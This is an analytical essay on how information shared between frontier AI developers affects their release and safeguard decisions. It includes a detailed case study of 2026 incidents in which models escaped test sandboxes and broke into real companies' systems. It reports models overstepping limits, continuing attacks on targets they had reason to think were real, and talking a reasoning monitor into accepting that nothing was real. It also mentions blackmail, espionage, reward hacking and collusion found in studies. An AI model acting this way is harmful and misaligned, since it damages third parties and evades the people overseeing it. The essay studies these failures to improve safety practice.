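# Do frontier AI developers make better risk decisions when they have information from outside their own organisations?

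## What outside information is there, and which decisions could it change?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It decides when a model is ready for use and what protections to put around it, based mostly on what it knows about its own models. Outside information is information about AI risks that a developer did not produce itself, such as a rival's account of something that went wrong, a warning from a government, or a flaw that a user reports. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, argued that developers would make better decisions about risk if they had more outside information. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the kind of decision and the kind of information.

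### What a developer decides

A model goes through several stages before customers can use it, and the developer can stop or change course at each. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a company document of November 2026, distinguishes research, when the company trains and tests a model in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment); internal deployment, when it uses the model in-house; and external deployment, when people outside the company get access.

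The earliest choice is whether to start a training run or continue one under way, and developers do sometimes stop. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, and kept its largest planned run on hold. The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of this kind.

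Next, the developer makes the release decision, choosing whether to deploy a model, delay it, restrict it to certain users or withhold it. The term also covers use inside the company, because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI models, one of them still unreleased, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*.

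With each of these choices, developers also choose safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as safety training, filters, monitoring, limits on access and containment during tests. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on which safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them.

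Developers tie these choices to test results in a published policy called a safety framework. If tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before the model moves to the next stage. For example, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy defined levels of capability, matched them with required protections, and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic changed the policy substantially in February 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, one of which is biology and chemistry.

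The test results on which developers base these decisions have known gaps. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that such tests measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses. Testers may also give the model fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will, and so underestimate what it can do. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the score. Outside information could help modestly by providing a check on the developer's own results. More ambitiously, it could reveal a risk the developer had not thought to test for, which might lead to a new assessment or a change of plan.

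### What the information is about

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they agreed to share three kinds of information, which the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists as vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Kolt and colleagues consider a wider range of information, including incidents, near misses and records of how safeguards have performed.

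An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a security or safety boundary. If one developer's model escapes its sandbox during a hacking test, another developer that hears of it can postpone its own test until it has checked its own sandbox, and can search its old logs for escapes that nobody noticed. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an AI agent might write a working attack but be unable to launch it because the network link is down. Other developers would want to know about this before giving their own agents a live connection. Information about near misses is harder to find. When Kolt and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database, a public collection, held more than 2,000 reports, all of tangible harms from deployed AI systems, and did not track near misses.

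A capability of concern is an ability that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. If one company's tests show that its new model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in software, a company a few months behind has some reason to expect the same of its own next model. The second company can prepare the relevant test before training ends, or plan to give the model only to users it has vetted. It is often useful to know how a model compares with existing tools. Kolt and colleagues want reports on biological capabilities to cover how much a model improves on existing methods that don't use AI. A model that adds nothing to what a library and a search engine provide gives a weak reason for delay.

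Information about weaknesses and threats concerns attacks on the models themselves. The standard example of a weakness is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, so a developer that learns of one in time can delay a release while it adjusts its filters. Information about threats covers who is attacking and how. A developer that learns a criminal group is trying to steal trained models could respond by giving fewer staff access to its own.

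The last kind of outside information is about which safeguards have worked. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with its expanded monitoring switched on. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A developer that doesn't monitor its training runs this closely could treat that result as a reason to start, but with some caution. The company that built the monitoring also ran the replay, on an incident it already understood, and a single replay can't show how often the system would raise false alarms or miss a different kind of attack.

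Reports of failed safeguards may be even more useful. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many AI safeguards are recent and that some lack a sustained record of real-world use, so no single developer can have seen many of the ways they fail.

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement also lists nine permitted uses for the information a member receives, which include better tests, better safeguards, monitoring, incident response plans, and internal policies. The list does not include delaying or withholding a model, though a member could presumably do either through its internal policies. As written, the permitted uses mostly concern which safeguards to choose, and much less whether to go ahead with a model.

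### Where it comes from

Rival developers are the obvious source of outside information, since they run similar models and meet similar problems. Axios reported that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests.

Governments can contribute expertise that a company lacks. Kolt and colleagues propose a scheme in which a developer might report a new cyber or biological capability to national security specialists, who could then suggest further tests.

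An outside evaluator is a government institute, non-profit or firm that tests a developer's model or reviews its safety work. Its findings count as outside information, even when they are about the developer's own model, because the developer did not produce them. In November 2026 OpenAI said it would give four such organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, deep access to its internal systems. The company hopes they will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

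Independent researchers and users also find flaws, and some developers pay them for it. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that rewards people who find jailbreaks of concern, and hundreds have taken part. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all those participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete in October, though this is Anthropic's own judgement of its own system. If that judgement holds up, it suggests that a developer can learn to produce some kinds of outside information for itself, and that getting them from outsiders then becomes less valuable to it.

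This seems less likely for information about harm in the wider world. Ziosi and colleagues note that many harms appear only after other companies have built a model into their products. The first people to see these harms are the users of those products, or the victims. Hugging Face, one such victim, detected the intrusion and made it public, and OpenAI then investigated and traced the attack to its own models. So a developer can learn from outsiders what its own systems have done.

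### The argument and its five steps

Kolt and colleagues give three goals for reporting: to raise awareness of risks, improve industry practice, and let policymakers see what is going on. Only the second bears directly on developers' own decisions. Kolt and colleagues argue briefly that if developers share what they know about risks and ways of dealing with them, each can design better safety practices. A developer may revise its safety framework after it learns of new capabilities or risks. It might also improve its emergency plans, internal audits and customer screening.

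They also argue that a company has a reason to be more careful if it must report its test results and knows that experts will check them. That may well be true, but it is an effect of scrutiny, and it would hold even if no other developer read the reports. The question here is how the information affects the company that receives it.

On that effect, the paper offers reasoning and comparisons with aviation, healthcare and finance, but no measurements. In 2024 there was little to measure. The word "may" in the claim about safety frameworks is accurate, because the paper describes something a developer could do and gives no case in which one did it and the outcome improved.

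Outside information improves a decision only if it exists, reaches the developer, is credible to the people there, changes the decision, and changes it for the better. To take invented numbers, if each of these five steps happened four times in five, independently of the others, a piece of information would improve a decision only about one time in three. The overall claim can therefore be fairly weak even if each step is plausible.

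Information may be missing because nobody looked for it. Kolt and colleagues concede that a legal duty to disclose the results of safety tests might deter some developers from testing rigorously. Information that does exist may not reach the people who need it most. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this can happen in sharing schemes when nobody has the clear job of receiving the information.

A developer may also doubt, in good faith, what another company reports. Companies can misreport results, by accident or on purpose. Even an honestly reported result might not carry over to a different company's model if it changes with small differences in how the test is set up.

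The information also has to change what the developer does. Ziosi and colleagues find little consensus on how developers should act on the results of external assessments. One of the two main objections to the whole argument is that developers often fail to act on what they already know, so more information would not fix the real problem. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) describes a possible case. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had left out safeguards its framework required once its GPT-5.3-Codex model reached "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also operate independently over long periods, and that this model had not been shown to do so. A rival's test results would not have settled this disagreement about what the framework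 required.

In the failures described so far, little is lost beyond the effort of sharing, because the developer decides as it would have anyway. If the information leads it to take a more dangerous course, however, it would have done better not to know. The other main objection is therefore that knowing what rivals can do, or how little they do about safety, can encourage a developer to take more risk. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) notes a worry of this kind, that competitors might use training dates to change their own development and release plans. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not increase.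 OpenAI would then be revising its framework in response to outside information, much as Kolt and colleagues imagined, but presumably to loosen its requirements.

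## When does more information improve a decision, in theory?

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected improvement in a decision's outcome from learning something before deciding. To calculate it for a developer, start with the expected loss from the best choice it could make now. Then work out what it would choose after each message it might receive, and average the losses from those choices, giving more weight to the likelier messages. The value of the information is the difference between the two figures:

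```
V  =  min_a E[L(a, s)]  −  Σ_m P(m) × min_a E[L(a, s) | m]
```

Here L(a, s) is the loss from action a if the true state of the world is s, P(m) is the probability of receiving message m, and min_a means the developer takes the action with the lowest expected loss. The calculation takes place before any message arrives, so a developer can be right to seek information that turns out to mislead it.

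### Why free information shouldn't hurt

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the expected value of information, V, is never negative when the information is free. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) credits Hosiasson with an earlier version of the idea, from 1931, and Frank Ramsey with another, in an unpublished note.

To prove this, Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two halves of the formula differ only in whether the decision-maker picks an action before or after averaging over the messages. Someone who sees the message before picking can disregard it and do what they would have done anyway, so they can't expect to do worse. They can expect to do better if there is some chance of a message that would change their action. If no message would, V is zero.

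Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied the related problem of how to tell whether one source of information is better than another. He called a source more informative if people who use it can do at least as well in every possible decision, whatever the consequences of each choice. This is true whenever the other source is a garbled version of it, with random noise mixed in. Blackwell also proved the converse for cases with two possible states of the world, such as a model that either has a flaw or doesn't.

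Good's theorem assumes that the decision-maker revises her beliefs correctly and acts on them, and that getting the information doesn't change the situation. Skyrms illustrates how the last assumption can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello lights a match to check that it's dry, and so has no match when he needs one. AI developers have had a similar problem, since in some of their tests of whether a model could hack into companies, the model hacked into real ones. The theorem also leaves out rivals, who may react to what a developer knows.

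Some philosophers doubt the theorem even for a person acting alone. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it fails for people with imprecise beliefs, on plausible theories of how such people should act. A developer that can say only that the chance of a flaw is between 1% and 20% may be in this position. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that gathering information before acting is rational only when it makes your action depend on the answer to a question. For a release decision, their advice is much the same as Good's, because on both accounts information that could never change the choice has no value.

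### A release decision, worked through

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. Releasing a flawed model costs 100. The developer can add a safeguard that prevents all the harm but costs 8 whether or not the model is flawed. (These numbers are invented, and the units could be millions of dollars.) Based on this information alone, the developer should release the model without the safeguard, because its expected loss is 5% of 100, or 5, which is less than 8. It should add the safeguard only if it comes to think the chance of a flaw is above 8%.

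Now suppose the developer can get a strong warning from other developers' experience. The warning appears for 80% of models that have the flaw and 10% of models that don't. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 have the flaw and 40 of those draw a warning, while 95 of the 950 sound models also draw one. The chance of a flaw after a warning is therefore 40 in 135, or about 30%, so the developer should add the safeguard. If no warning appears, the chance drops to 10 in 865, or about 1.2%, and the developer should release the model as it is.

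Over the 1,000 models, the safeguards cost 1,080 and the 10 missed flaws cost 1,000. This reduces the expected loss per model from 5 to about 2.1, so the warning is worth about 2.9. It is worth this much even though most warnings are false alarms, because the safeguard costs much less than the harm. Perfect information would be worth 4.6, since the developer would use the safeguard only in the 5% of cases that need it.

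A weak warning, which appears in 50% of flawed cases and 40% of sound ones, changes the developer's estimate of the risk but not its decision. The chance of a flaw is about 6.2% after a warning and 4.2% without one. Both figures are below 8%, so the developer releases the model without the safeguard either way, and its expected loss is still 5.

| | No information | Strong warning | Weak warning |
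|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flaw if a warning appears | – | 29.6% | 6.2% |
| Chance of a flaw if none appears | 5% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| Best choice after a warning | – | Add the safeguard | Release as it is |
| Expected loss | 5 | 2.1 | 5 |
| Value of the information | – | 2.9 | 0 |

The weak warning is a garbled version of the strong one in Blackwell's sense. A careless messenger could produce it by passing on the strong warning only 53% of the time and raising an alarm 39% of the time when there was no warning to pass on. The developer would then hear an alarm in 50% of flawed cases and 40% of sound ones, the same rates as with the weak warning. So nobody should prefer the weak warning to the strong one, whatever decision they face.

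Often neither source is a garbled version of the other, and then which is better depends on the decision. For example, a broad warning that appears in 99% of flawed cases but also in 40% of sound ones is worse than the strong warning in the example above, because its false alarms lead to too many unnecessary safeguards. But if releasing a flawed model causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the developer would add the safeguard by default. The strong warning then becomes worthless, because even when it doesn't appear, the remaining 1.2% chance of a flaw is too high to go without the safeguard. The broad warning misses so few flaws that the developer can leave out the safeguard when no warning appears, which reduces its expected loss from 8 to about 3.9.

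So a developer that is already careful gains from outside information mostly when it learns where it can safely be less careful. This improves its decisions in theory, but the improvement depends heavily on the 99% figure. If the broad warning actually missed one flaw in five, the developer would do worse by relying on it than by keeping the safeguard.

### What makes information valuable

To improve a decision, information must be credible and able to change the choice, which are the two conditions the example quantifies. It must also arrive in time and be relevant to the developer's own system.

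A warning changes the choice in the original example only if it is at least 1.65 times as likely when the model is flawed as when it's sound. The strong warning is eight times as likely, so it changes the choice, but the weak one is only 1.25 times as likely, so it doesn't. The threshold depends on the costs, including how much of the harm falls on the developer itself. If the safeguard cost 40 instead of 8, even the strong warning would make no difference. The same report can therefore be valuable to one company and useless to another whose remedy is more expensive.

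Late warnings lose value quickly. If the strong warning arrives after half the harm has happened, the safeguard can prevent a loss of only 50, and the warning is worth about 0.9 instead of 2.9. Delaying the release until the warning system has had time to work also causes a loss, and if that loss is more than 2.9, the developer should release without waiting.

The developer may also doubt the warning. Suppose it thinks there's an even chance that the warnings are pure noise, appearing equally often whether or not the model is flawed. After a warning, it would then put the chance of a flaw at about 17%, which still justifies the safeguard, but the value of the warning falls to about 1.3. If the developer thinks there is less than about a one in eight chance that the warnings are informative, their value is zero.

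Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to uncertain information, so doubt about information can reduce its value to zero but can't make it negative. The theorem doesn't cover a developer that misjudges its sources, and misplaced trust can make information harmful. If the warnings are noise and the developer believes them, it pays for safeguards at random and its expected loss rises from 5 to 5.4.

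A rival's warning loses value if the rival's experience may not apply to the developer's own model, just as it would if the developer doubted the report. The actual relevance of other companies' experience matters most for rare events, where the developer has the least experience of its own.

### Why rare events are a special case

A developer can learn about frequent failures by testing its own model, but rare ones are easy to miss. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each prompt only three times in its quickest tests. Most prompts showed no failures, and the models looked largely safe.

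Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives a sense of how rare a serious failure can be. The company's search for break-ins by its own models covered 141,006 runs of hacking tests, and found six in which a Claude model had got into a real organisation's systems. That is about one run in 23,500. If another developer had 10,000 comparable runs with the same underlying rate, its chance of seeing no such failure would be:

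```
(1 − 6/141,006)^10,000  ≈  0.65
```

So about two times in three, this developer would search its logs, find nothing, and perhaps conclude that its tests were secure. It wouldn't have good grounds for that conclusion, because 10,000 clean runs rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 10,000, which is seven times the rate that Anthropic found.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the developer would need about 70,000 runs. Seven developers with 10,000 runs each would have that many between them. If they pooled their results, all seven would probably learn of a problem that most of them would have missed alone.

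### Where the calculation breaks down

These calculations assume that every run is independent and has the same chance of producing an event, which is far from true. Four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise, and in all four the model attacked the same real company because the fictional target happened to share its name with a live website. If those four count as one event, there were three events, and the chance that the other developer would see none rises from 65% to about 81%.

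Even three may be too many, because all three incidents happened in test environments from one outside company, Irregular, and in each case a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the internet. The number of runs may matter less than whether a developer has an open connection of this kind. Suppose that one developer in ten has one, and its failure rate is ten times Anthropic's average while everyone else's is zero. A developer picked at random would then have a 90% chance of seeing nothing in 10,000 runs, but one with the open connection would almost certainly see a failure. Anthropic's report would be useful to such a developer mainly as a reason to check its connections, and hardly at all as an estimate of a failure rate.

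The count was also too low. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a fourth incident, in transcripts its search had missed, which brought the total to seven runs. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of tests and training, and found nothing else as serious. Seven in 481 million is a far lower rate than six in 141,006, though both counts cover nearly the same incidents. Another developer would have to decide which set of transcripts its own runs resemble before using either rate.

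Models from the same company also behave differently. Anthropic simulated parts of the incidents and measured how often each of eight Claude models took a severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system. The rate ranged from 12% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 82% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic warns against reading much into the absolute figures, because the automated tester was designed to bring out bad behaviour. Still, the gap is so wide that it is hard to give a single failure rate for Claude, let alone for AI models in general.

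The test environments differ as well. OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, while Anthropic's went through a connection that someone had left open by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Adding these cases together would give a count of attacks by AI models during tests, but not a rate that any one developer could apply to its own tests.

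Statisticians deal with this by partial pooling, in which each group's estimate draws on the other groups' data, but only as far as the groups seem to be alike. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) sets out a model of this kind for test questions that come in clusters. With developers in place of clusters, and with the average rate and the degree of similarity taken as known, a developer that has seen k failures in n runs would estimate its own rate as:

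```
(k + d × θ) / (n + d)
```

Here θ is the average rate across developers, and d measures how similar the developers are. In effect, the developer adds d runs from the others to its own. Suppose a developer has had 10,000 clean runs, and θ is Anthropic's original rate. If d is a million, the developer should estimate its own rate at about one in 24,000, almost the same as Anthropic's. If d is 10,000, it should estimate half Anthropic's rate, or one in 47,000. If d is only 100, it should estimate one in 2.4 million, and it has learned almost nothing from Anthropic's experience. Most disagreement about how useful outside information is for rare events could be expressed as disagreement about d.

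### How far findings carry over between models

Some similarity is likely, because developers build their models by similar methods. The largest study of shared mistakes, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

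Models from the same company had more errors in common. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this pattern extends to safety failures, frontier developers can learn more from each other than from the makers of weaker models.

Different models also seem to make similar errors of judgement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. But neither study tested dangerous behaviour, and models from different developers might share gaps in knowledge without sharing a tendency to break out of sandboxes.

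Studies of harmful behaviour suggest that different developers' models share kinds of failure more than they share failure rates. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated scenarios where a model could reach its goal only by doing something harmful. According to the company's summary, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major developer sometimes blackmailed people, helped with corporate espionage or did similar things. A developer that read this would have had good reason to run the same scenarios on its next model.

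It would have had much less idea what result to expect. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten frontier models on 35 similar scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved in almost none of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 62% of the time on average and up to 85% in some conditions.

Models also misbehave in different ways. In one set of tests in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 tended to get round restrictions in several steps, while DeepSeek-R1 broke them directly. A monitor that one developer designed to catch blatant violations might therefore miss much of the misbehaviour of another developer's model.

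At least one study suggests that a developer's earlier models may be no better a guide to its new ones than other developers' models are. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) put models in charge of simulated businesses and counted the emails in which they lied, manipulated or proposed collusion. The rates varied more than four times as much between versions from one developer as between the averages for different developers. Some models sent only a few dozen emails, so the figures for individual models are uncertain.

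The same study also shows that results from one test may not carry over to another. Every model sent at least one such email in half or more of its runs, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had looked nearly faultless on *AM-Bench*.

*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) measured transfer more directly, by taking failures found in one model and trying them on another. It tested AI meeting assistants, and counted an answer as a failure if the meeting's transcript didn't support it. Among OpenAI's models, failures of the strongest one reappeared in weaker ones 51% to 54% of the time, while failures of weaker models reappeared in stronger ones only 17% to 20% of the time. On this evidence, a company slightly behind the frontier stands to gain more from a leader's reports than the leader gains in return.

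Even the lower figure, 17%, might be enough to act on. In the release example, the developer should add the safeguard once the chance of a flaw passes 8%, which is well below 17%. If the safeguard cost 40, only the higher rates would be enough. This all assumes that dangerous flaws carry over about as often as mistakes about meetings do, and that they carry over between companies as well as within one, neither of which the study can show.

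*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that if any frontier model shows serious misalignment (roughly, pursuing something its developers did not intend), other developers should by default explain in their risk reports why they don't expect the same of their own models. The argument is that the likely causes, such as rewards that fail to capture what the developer wanted, aren't specific to one company's training methods.

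A test by Anthropic gives some support to this focus on causes. Anthropic put eight of its production models through a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, and none carried out the attack. But a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 38% of runs, after Anthropic had deliberately trained it in a way that encouraged reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is marked). A rival that knew only what OpenAI's models had done might take the results from the eight production models as proof that it had no such problem. If it also knew about the link with reward hacking, it could look for signs of reward hacking in its own training. The eight results are weak reassurance anyway, because a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently on the real internet.

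## Did one developer's disclosure change what other developers did?

In the summer of 2026, four frontier developers found that their models had broken into real companies during hacking tests. OpenAI announced its case on July 21, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar break-ins. Meta and Google later confirmed breaches too. The companies gave dates for much of this, so we can check how far one company's disclosure changed what the others did.

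### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of problems that tests how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the most the models could do, it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The models worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, but they could download software packages through an internal server called Artifactory. From July 8 they exploited flaws in this server to get online, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, looking for anything that might help them pass the test.

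Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it. On July 19, OpenAI began investigating after an alert about unusual activity on its own network, and on July 20 its staff connected that activity to the attack. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said publicly that its models were responsible.

OpenAI could have raised the alarm sooner. It acknowledged in its technical report of August 26 that in late May an internal team had seen models leaving each other messages on the server and getting onto the internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the run. On July 5 responders found that models had taken administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. It also told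 JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw, but doesn't seem to have warned other developers.

### Anthropic searches its own tests

OpenAI gave few technical details in its first announcement, but it did say that the attack had begun inside a closed test, which was enough for Anthropic to act on. Anthropic says that on July 23 it began reviewing every hacking test in which Claude could have got online. It found suspicious transcripts within hours and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By the next day it had identified three breaches. On July 27 it told the three affected organisations and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, and on July 30 it published an account.

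The earliest breach was in April, when Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company that shared a name with its fictional target. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran. In the third test, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known that the test machines were connected to the internet, and the two victims that Anthropic was initially able to reach hadn't noticed anything.

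Probably nothing else would have brought these breaches to light that month. US Congressman Greg Casar had written to Anthropic in August with questions about them. In his follow-up letter, Casar (2026) concluded that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. No one can know whether those systems would have caught them eventually, but the April breach had already gone unnoticed for three months.

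From July 16, the industry could know that an AI agent had carried out a serious attack, but Anthropic hasn't described any review it began in response. It acted two days after OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from a supposedly closed test. This suggests that the most useful thing OpenAI disclosed was where the attack had started, because any company with similar tests could check for the same problem. But the two announcements were only five days apart, and Anthropic may have been slow to react to the first for ordinary reasons.

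### What Anthropic changed

Most of what Anthropic did next was a response to its own three breaches. It had relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, so it added others. It built a classifier (a small model that sorts text or actions into types) that detects attempts to escape from a test, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic kept its external cyber evaluations on hold while it drew up rules for the organisations that run them. These organisations must now, by default, keep tests off the internet, confirm before each evaluation that the environment is closed, and monitor the model in real time. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "you should not access the internet", because Claude had been falsely told that it had no access.

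Anthropic also paused training on its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the tasks it uses to train models) for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by August 31, though some environments still needed a manual review.

OpenAI's disclosure contributed to these changes indirectly, by leading Anthropic to look. It affected Anthropic's sandboxes more directly. Claude had never needed to break out of a sandbox, but Anthropic still moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation and set its models to search for ways out, and it gives OpenAI's experience as the reason for concentrating on this. So one developer strengthened a safeguard because of a failure that only another developer had suffered, as Kolt and colleagues predicted. This is only one example, and it depends on Anthropic's own account of its motives. Anthropic had also spent months using its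 models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes, so it might have made the change later anyway.

Two other measures in the August account had nothing to do with OpenAI or the July events, since both began in April, before Anthropic knew of any breach. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It also froze changes to its training environments for a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems.

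The April effort does help show what the disclosure added. Anthropic was already spending heavily on security, and it admitted that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other firms. More of the same work might not have found the problem, but Anthropic learned where to look from a report that a rival's test had leaked.

### The larger search and the fourth breach

Anthropic found its fourth breach in August while gathering transcripts for METR, the non-profit evaluator it had asked to review the incidents. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had committed the breach in January. Anthropic disclosed it on September 9, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

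The July search had missed it because Anthropic, which wanted to publish quickly, relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts. In its later search, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. As The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) points out, almost no other developer could run a search this large. A smaller company that took OpenAI's warning seriously and ran the best search it could afford might have found nothing and wrongly concluded that it was safe.

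Other developers could also draw a different lesson from the September account than from the July one. In July, Anthropic called the breaches closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. Anthropic later said it should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's written reasoning. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model usually continued the attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

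A developer that acted on the July account would have checked its network connections. With the September account, it would also have reason to test whether its models keep attacking when their targets look real. Anthropic has since added such tests to its own pre-release checks. The developer would also learn that when Anthropic ran its monitors on the old transcripts, the ones that block actions live reliably caught these behaviours. But the monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 breach, because the monitor accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

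Anthropic's explanation would therefore have been more accurate if it had waited until September to publish anything, but Irregular's other clients might have gone on using the same faulty tests in the meantime.

### Google, Meta and the testing firm they shared

Irregular tests the hacking abilities of models for several frontier developers. The breaches at Google and Meta, and all four at Anthropic, happened in environments that Irregular had built.

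In May, Google's model Gemini got into the systems of three companies. In one case the fictional target again had a real company's name, and Gemini guessed a password. In the other two it found login details in public repositories. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* (2026) reports that Google confirmed this on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google had not thought an announcement necessary because, in its view, Gemini had stopped itself each time and so its safety checks had worked.

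Anthropic's experience gives some reason to doubt this. In July, Anthropic pointed out that its internal research model stopped unprompted after identifying its target as real. When researchers re-ran that transcript, the model continued the attack most of the time, so the original stop may have been luck. Three stops in three cases are better evidence than one, but Google would need similar re-runs to show that Gemini stops reliably.

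Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 made changes inside another company's systems, according to a person who spoke to Mann for *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed the incident after The Information broke the story, and that it promised a full retrospective. SiliconANGLE's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed the incident on August 5 without naming the model, so it's unclear how far press coverage pushed Meta to disclose it.

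| Developer | Breach | When the developer knew | When the public knew | What led to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (fourth incident) | January | August | September 9 | Its own review, while preparing transcripts for METR |
| Anthropic (first three) | From April, one of them in June | July 24 | July 30 | Its own review, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Google | May | Late July at the latest | September 18 | A newspaper report |
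| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 21 | Its own investigation, after an internal alert |
| Meta | Not public | Not public | August 5 or 6 | A press report, by at least one account |

Anthropic says Irregular didn't know about the open connection until Anthropic's review found it, and Anthropic notified the firm on July 27. Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July and has since fixed the known faults on its side. If Irregular was passing on what Anthropic had told it, a warning that began with OpenAI reached Google, and probably Meta, by an unplanned route within about ten days.

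Irregular may have heard from OpenAI first. OpenAI has also disclosed an incident in one of Irregular's tests. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) that this incident was separate from the Hugging Face breach. The date of the incident and the date OpenAI told Irregular about it don't seem to be public.

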